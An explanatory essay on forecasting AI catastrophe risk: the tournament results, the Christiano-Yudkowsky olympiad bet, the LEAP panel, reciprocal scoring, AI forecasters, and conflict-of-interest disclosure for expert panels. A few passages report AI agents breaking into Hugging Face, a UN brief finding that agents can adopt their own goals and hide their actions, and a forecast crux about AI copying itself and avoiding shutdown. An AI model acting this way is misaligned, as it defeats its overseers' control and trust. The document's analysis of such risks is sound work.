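AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. A forecast of 8.6% for that outcome gets a Brier score of 0.84, and a forecast of 2.3% gets 0.95. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that an uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored.

The experts were still less wrong. The likelihood ratio of 3.7 in the table means that the result was 3.7 times as probable under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. A reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress should now assign a probability of about 79% (3.7 divided by 4.7) to the experts being the group that does.

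Language models improved faster than nearly anyone expected, and this explains much of all four results. The results therefore aren't independent, and multiplying the four ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, overstates the evidence. Its weight is closer to that of one or two surprises than of four.

The olympiad result should change a reader's estimate of extinction risk only if the same beliefs lie behind both forecasts. A reader who also gave the groups equal weight on extinction would start at 1.69%, halfway between 3% and 0.38%. That estimate should rise to about 2.4% if a group that is right about the olympiad is also right about extinction, and stay at 1.69% if the two questions are unrelated. A reader who sees a one-in-four chance that they are linked should end up at about 1.9%.

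Forecasts that come due are probably a weak guide to who is right in longer-range disputes about catastrophe. Like seed questions about AI's capabilities, they don't test whether people can control what they build.

The institute also compared each tournament participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. This makes it hard to settle the dispute by weighting experts by past accuracy, at least with the questions answered so far.

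Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were more accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on two climate questions. This may be why their advantage on AI didn't carry over. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

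Individual forecasters of both types did far better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple formulas do especially well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

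Forecasters had underestimated AI before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. The actual results fell far out in the tails of the distributions that experts and superforecasters gave. The record looks better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts were mostly close.

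More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which experts gave 9% and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to one. People who predict that nothing dramatic will happen can therefore gain credit only slowly, by being right many times. (Relying on one philosopher's opinion is also an odd way to settle a question, though at least everyone knows whom to ask.)

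### A wager on the same olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had recorded a disagreement about the olympiad several months before the tournament began. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, with large economic effects before anything drastic happened. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps and thought the path to drastic change was hard to predict. They had argued about this at length but had trouble finding a near-term event on which their predictions differed.

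Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed to forecast whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win gold under competition conditions. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They bet no money. If it happened, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit" of credit, which is a factor of two, like the ratio between 16% and 8%.

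Christiano also wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from perhaps 25% to 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%. Few people in this debate have stated so exactly, and so far ahead, what would change their minds. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Neither solved the hardest, which was consistent with Christiano's forecast that AI had a below 4% chance of doing so.

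The wording of this bet also affected who won. Christiano and Yudkowsky took the idea from an existing challenge that required the AI to be open source before the contest. Yudkowsky objected that this rule could produce a "no" even if the ability existed, and they bet on the ability alone. Neither winning system was open source, so Christiano would have won under the challenge's rule.

One bit of evidence, a factor of two in favour of Yudkowsky's picture of AI progress, leaves plenty of room for doubt. Yudkowsky himself may have thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano said at the time that a larger portfolio of bets would have been better.

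A more spectacular result can do even less to settle the dispute. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which seems to settle the 2023 follow-up's question about famous mathematical problems. If so, it favours the sceptics' forecast by two to one. But neither group can fairly claim it as vindication, because both had expected such a proof to barely change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

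### Asking the same experts again

A tournament records what people thought in one year. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, plans to survey the same computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month for three years, together with members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

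In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time. It had asked in summer 2025 how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The first two rows of the table give the average answers of people who took part both times. The other rows are from the two waves of spring and early summer 2026.

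| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
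| Share who expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters on the repeated question fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. In 2022, the superforecasters expected less from AI than the experts did. Compared with the experts, they now expect AI to complete long software tasks sooner and think a serious accident or attack is more likely, yet more of them think AI will be good for the country. In 2026, both groups differ more from the public than from each other.

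LEAP asked experts to forecast the risk of catastrophe separately under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gives a 2% chance under slow progress, and a 10% chance under rapid progress, that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. In their written reasons, the experts disagree partly about whether smaller disasters would force governments to act before any disaster grew that large.

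A pair of forecasts like this connects the near future to the distant one more directly than the tournament's accuracy scores did. By the end of 2030, people will know roughly which scenario they are in, and each expert has already stated what that would imply for the longer term. The forecasts don't prove that speed alone accounts for the fivefold difference, since a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too, such as how hard companies and countries were racing.

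Somebody still has to decide which scenario came true, and LEAP has had trouble with this. An early question asked participants to predict how LEAP's own panellists would classify AI progress in 2030. On average, participants predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and the first write-up presented this figure as the chance that progress would be rapid. But an expert could be sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and also sure that the other 77% would outvote them. An outside reader was able to catch the error because the exact question was public. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then corrected both its report and the post.

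Some of LEAP's forecasts come due within months. In spring 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

### Scoring questions that nobody can check in time

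Prizes for accuracy don't work for questions about 2100, because most forecasters won't be alive to collect them. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. The organisers choose people with good forecasting records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and reward each person for being close to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully has a good reason to do the same, because the two teams are most likely to agree if both try to find the right answer.

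Researchers first tested whether people forecast as accurately when scored against other forecasts as when scored against real outcomes, using questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021, nearly 1,300 people predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. The researchers told one group that it would be scored against the real outcomes, and another that it would be scored against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that accuracy wouldn't count. The first two groups' central estimates were equally accurate, and both beat the third group's. When the researchers scored full ranges instead, the group predicting the superforecasters' forecasts did slightly worse than the group predicting real outcomes.

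In the second test, two teams of about a dozen forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their combined median forecast of deaths was too low. They forecast 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Nearly 379,000 people died in 2020, and almost 317,000 more by late September 2021. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings. It gave less support to a three-week stay-at-home order, which the forecasters considered the most effective single policy.

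The danger is that forecasters will copy the view they expect from others. A simplified version of the model in the paper shows how. If someone cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, the best answer is

forecast = (α × own estimate + π × expected median of the other team) / (α + π)

A superforecaster might privately put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% but expect the other team's median to be 0.4%. If reporting their true view and winning the prize for predicting that median matter equally to them, their best answer is 2.7%. If the prize matters three times as much, it is about 1.6%. The payments would therefore lead the organisers to record less disagreement than exists.

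In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters who responded admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, by about 15% on average. Karger and colleagues argue that the incentive to misreport disappears if forecasters trust the other team to be unbiased. They also recommend large teams, because someone on the other team is then likely to find the same information. If each of 50 people on that team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

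Those defences suit epidemics better than AI risk. The argument for honest answers assumes that everyone who works hard on a question expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. The worried experts and sceptics of 2023 worked hard for eight weeks and still disagreed. Under reciprocal scoring, a dissenter who correctly thinks everyone else is wrong loses money for saying so, yet a record of disagreement should protect that person. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless propose the method for existential risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. It would be safer to ask each forecaster for both a private belief and a prediction of the other team's median, and pay only for the prediction. Comparing the two numbers would also show which forecasters know that they are in a minority.

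### When machines do the forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. In summer 2026, the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, people still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so the choice of systems also matters a great deal.

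ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to extrapolate their score. On some questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market. *The copier line* finds that none of the 527 forecasters on the site has demonstrably beaten that price, so a system could do very well on those questions by copying it.

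Even so, good short-range forecasts have become far cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Cheap forecasts would make it practical to study combinations of cruxes, which the 2023 follow-up left out. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, more than any panel of people would agree to work through. An AI system could estimate the probability of each combination and repeat the exercise every month, leaving a dated record. Two opponents could then focus on the few reasonably likely combinations that would change their views most. They would still have to say for themselves how much their views would change.

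AI forecasters are weakest on the questions that matter most to this dispute. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how probable one event is if another happens. It is now testing them on a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, that year.

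## What must be published for an outsider to check the record?

When a panel puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, outsiders usually have to take the figure on trust. To check it, they need to know who answered, what those people stood to gain, what their initial answers were, and which views the organisers left out. Organisers can publish most of this, but some experts will answer frankly only if part of it stays private.

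### Who answered, and who pays them

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places on the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to the UN's FAQ on the panel. The Secretary-General proposed the members and the General Assembly appointed them. The published criteria cover expertise, discipline, gender and region, but not what candidates think about AI risk. An outsider can count 19 women and 21 men, but can't tell whether the members are more worried about AI than the applicants were as a whole. The application form could have asked for a few standard probabilities. If the median applicant had then given 5% for one of them and the median member 15%, readers would know that selection had raised the median.

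Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they argue that outsiders can't tell whether the panel prioritized a topic because it matters most or because of who was on the panel.

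Members' jobs raise a similar question. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft among them. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists co-chair Yoshua Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. On 21 September 2026, the panel released a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's conclusion that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. At an event in New York the same day, panel member Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026).

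A suspicious reader could use these affiliations to argue for bias in any direction. Barral's employer might gain if the public thought AI was safe, or if it thought a rival was careless. LawZero might gain if people took the danger seriously. None of this shows that anyone distorted a finding, and a job title doesn't give an outsider enough information to investigate whether someone did.

Four days after the brief, the British outlet Byline Times published an investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). It reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel has assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN's FAQ and membership list neither confirm nor refute the claim about donors. The FAQ requires members to disclose financial, professional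 and personal interests that could create a conflict, but it doesn't include their disclosures. Tucker and colleagues had already pointed out in July that the panel's first report contained no individual declarations. The report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions.

Other bodies disclose different amounts about their experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's disclosure form in a searchable database, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces the UN panel's position to its founding resolution, which left open how the panel would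 set its rules because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy.

Some organisations want to exclude experts with conflicts of interest altogether. The EU's rules for its scientific panel on AI, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), call for experts who are independent of any AI provider. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, thinks even careful management of conflicts can't work, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics. But a panel without company researchers loses their knowledge of models and test results that outsiders haven't seen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise in which the core committee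 would have no direct ties to industry or government, and each working group would have at most three industry-linked specialists.

In a record of disagreement, disclosing members' conflicts of interest matters more than excluding the members who have them. A member with a conflict of interest can skew a report that has to reach one conclusion, but a record can print that member's view next to the name of their employer.

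### Names, aliases and delays

A report cannot name an expert's employer if the expert is anonymous. The 272-expert Delphi study names many of its panellists as co-authors and thanks others, but links no answer to a name. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with a stake in AI, but argue that anonymous, aggregated answers limit how much those interests could influence the results.

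Anonymity protects employees who want to contradict their company, but it doesn't prevent others from skewing their ratings to help it. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm. If five of them had each moved 20 percentage points away from "catastrophic", the panel's average for that category would have fallen by almost three points, whether or not they were named. An outsider could look for such an effect only if the data recorded each expert's type of employer.

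Pseudonyms let an outsider check part of the record without learning who the experts are. In the 2023 project on existential catastrophe, Rosenberg and colleagues gave the sceptics aliases beginning with letters from A to K and the worried group aliases from P to Z. They also converted all quotations to American English so that spelling wouldn't reveal anyone's identity. Because one alias covers everything a person contributed, a reader can compare a participant's reasons with their forecasts and notice a contradiction, but can't check who paid the participant.

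Adding that information could identify people in so small a group. Only two of the 11 sceptics were domain experts, so a column for profession would narrow each of their aliases to two people. Organisers could instead publish totals, such as how many people in each group had worked for an AI developer or received money from the study's funder. Readers would treat the group's median differently if nine of the 11 had such ties than if none had.

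Delayed disclosure is another compromise. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, when the remarks can no longer move markets. An AI project could leave the list of names and aliases with an independent archive, which would release it in January 2031, once the forecasts for 2030 have come due. Participants would have to agree at the start. The delay protects them while the dispute is most heated, but governments use the results during that same period, before outsiders can check the names. Some people might also refuse because they don't know whom they'll be working for by then.

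### What the organisers should keep

Summary figures can be correct and still hide what people believed. One of the 2023 cruxes was whether, by 2030, people would expect the development of weapons or technologies capable of causing human extinction. According to the published medians, the sceptics would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.75% if people did expect this and 0.19% if they did not. Both figures are above the group's overall median of 0.12%. No one could consistently hold all three estimates, because a person's estimate today has to lie between their two possible later ones. But the medians can come from different people, so each sceptic's answers may have been consistent, and an outsider can check this only if the individual answers are published.

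The Forecasting Research Institute's public online repository, *adversarial-collab*, contains the analysis code, each participant's conditional forecasts, and 73 saved versions of the files. The institute has also released anonymised data and code for its 2022 tournament. With these files, an outsider can rerun the calculations, replace the median with another average, or drop a participant to see whether the result changes.

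The organisers also disclose which numbers they calculated themselves. They asked participants for their estimate if a crux came true, then calculated what that estimate must be if the crux didn't. Half of the conditional figures are therefore the organisers' calculations. Publishing these without labelling them would attribute opinions to participants who might reject them.

Reasons for changes are just as important to publish, and version histories of code don't contain them. From a list of first and last answers, a reader can't tell whether someone changed their mind or just corrected a typing error, as one sceptic did. One worried participant went from 60% to 30% during the project, partly because public opinion seemed to have become more open to slowing AI research. A reader who knows that reason can tell that the estimate ought to rise again if public opinion shifts back.

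Earlier versions of the text should be published too. The UN panel issued its September brief as an "advance unedited version". If the final version softens a finding, readers should be able to compare the two and find out who asked for the change.

### How much room should a small minority get?

A record that presents two sides in equal columns can create false balance even if every statement in it is true. Many newspapers did this for years by pairing a climate scientist with a contrarian in the same story, and readers reasonably concluded that the field was evenly split. The 2023 project had 11 people on each side because the organisers recruited that many. In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This survey is better evidence than the project's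 even split of how common serious worry is, though it doesn't show how many researchers share the sceptics' 0.12% estimate.

A threshold for recording minority views would prevent false balance but exclude some good dissents. If a panel of 40 recorded only views held by at least a tenth of its members, it would leave out any view held by three or fewer. Even a lone dissenter can be right, as in 2002, when a single agency correctly rejected the main American judgement on Iraq's nuclear programme. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it handles minority positions, which would at least let readers see what the rule excludes.

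It would be better to decide whether a view enters the record separately from how much space it gets. A view could enter if someone who meets the panel's ordinary standard of expertise holds it, gives a reason that isn't already in the record, and names an observation that would count against it. The keeper would print the number of known supporters beside the view and give it as much space as the new argument needs. If the observation were made, the keeper would move the view to an archive with the date.

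Some recent statements do not yet meet that rule. New Vision reports that Jacob Coxon, who used to work at Anthropic and OpenAI, said in early September 2026 that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A survey of developers could check whether they believe this, but the forecast itself needs a probability. A former Google DeepMind engineer said it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's eradication, and would have to name evidence that would show it wasn't. The rule applies equally to LeCun's estimate of effectively zero. His argument that countermeasures always follow breakthroughs could be included in the record if he agreed, for example, that a serious AI harm left unchecked for five years would count against it.

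### A specimen record

The record below covers the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Its numbers come from Rosenberg and colleagues, whose project fills more of the fields than any of the larger surveys. "Empty" marks a field, or part of one, that published sources don't fill.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | By 2100, AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. |
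| Definition of collapse | World output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or a population below one million, continuously for at least a million years, starting before 2100. |
| Positions, May 2023 | Worried group: median 20%, mean 23.8%, range 2.4% to 55%. Sceptics: median 0.12%, mean 0.46%, range 0.0001% to 2%. |
| Worried group's reasons | Nobody knows how to align AI. Commercial and political incentives reward haste. The arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as people did with large mammals. |
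| Sceptics' reasons | Extinction needs many separate steps to go wrong, and killing everyone is hard. Safeguards can work without being perfect. Theory deserves little weight without real cases. |
| Approval of those reasons by the other side | **Empty.** |
| Evidence for | The UN panel found that the Hugging Face break-in combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, outside a laboratory (September 2026). |
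| Evidence against | People stopped that incident, and the panel's first explanation is neglect of basic cybersecurity. In October 2026, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because of their limited capabilities. |
| Cruxes with dates | Listed in the next table. |
| Dissents | Individual forecasts under aliases. Signed minority statements: **empty.** |
| Interests | Open Philanthropy paid for the project and its staff recommended worried participants. Individual declarations: **empty.** |
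| Change log | Worried median from 25% to 20% and sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%, April to May 2023, with most people's reasons. Later changes: **empty.** |

The cruxes below were all due by the end of 2030. Each pair of figures gives the worried group's median, then the sceptics'.

| Crux | Chance that it comes true | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it doesn't (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
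| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |

The approval field is the most disappointing gap, because the project came close to filling it by asking each group for the other's best arguments. Blake, a sceptic, wrote the worried group's case in character and complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". But the organisers didn't ask during the project whether participants felt understood. They did ask how satisfied participants were with the other group. Seven sceptics and six worried participants were satisfied, while one sceptic and three worried participants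 were not. Those answers can't replace approval, because someone can enjoy a discussion and still reject the other side's account of their view.

The evidence rows describe events of 2026 beside forecasts from 2023, and none of the 22 participants has published a forecast that takes the break-in into account. Bengio said at the New York event that experts still disagree about what can be "plausibly extrapolated" from what scientists know. A good record would therefore keep the observation (agents broke into a company's systems) separate from each side's view of what it implies, but these rows don't include those views.

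The positions row could also mislead a minister who took 0.12% to mean "no need to act". Many sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One, comparing a 1% chance of losing most of humanity with a 25% chance, wrote that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The record needs a field for what each group thinks should be done given its estimate, since the groups may disagree less about that than about the probability.

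An outsider might want to know more about the funder than the interests row includes. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, as a foundation with ties to Anthropic. An AI company's prospects depend partly on how dangerous governments think AI is, so those ties are relevant even if they did not affect any forecast.

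### How much work it takes, and who could do it

If everyone on the 2023 project had worked their group's median time (80 hours for the sceptics, 31 for the worried group), the total would be about 1,220 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, their time would cost roughly $244,000, excluding about 35 hours of moderated calls and the organisers' work. The discussions took two months, and the report appeared more than nine months after they ended. For comparison, the 2022 tournament took four months, and Saeri and colleagues published their results about seven months after their final round.

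Filling the gaps would take much less time than starting again. If each of the 22 experts spent four hours correcting and approving summaries, one hour declaring interests and five hours updating their forecasts, the total would be 220 hours, under a fifth of the original effort. An annual update of the forecasts alone would take 110 hours. These are guesses, and they assume that the same people would come back, but experts' time doesn't look like the main obstacle.

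Finding someone to keep the record may be harder. The UN panel is permanent, reports every year and already has a mandate to document disagreement. The UN's FAQ states that the panel's findings need no UN approval, which answers one worry Tucker and colleagues raised. But they point out that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the panel's secretariat, has its own policy aims. The panel's 40 members also have to publish together, so they will be tempted to understate their disagreements.

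The Forecasting Research Institute has the data and experience, but it would probably favour disputes that can be expressed as dated probabilities and give too little room to disagreements about values or concepts. Its projects also rely heavily on superforecasters, who made up most of the sceptics. METR knows the technical evidence better than most, but it depends on AI companies for access. It would also be recording a dispute that its own findings could decide, since they bear on the first crux in the table.

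National academies of science have long experience assembling panels and usually outlast changes of government. They would probably favour established researchers and move slowly in a field that changes within months. They also know that allegations of bias can undermine even a fully competent panel's report, as the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns.

No candidate for keeping the record is neutral. Among the 2023 questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds, so a keeper trusted by only one side would have little influence on the other. Each side could instead choose a keeper, and the two could share a public repository that lets them add entries but not delete them. Anyone could copy the files, so somebody with the earlier version would soon catch a keeper who quietly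 rewrote an old forecast.
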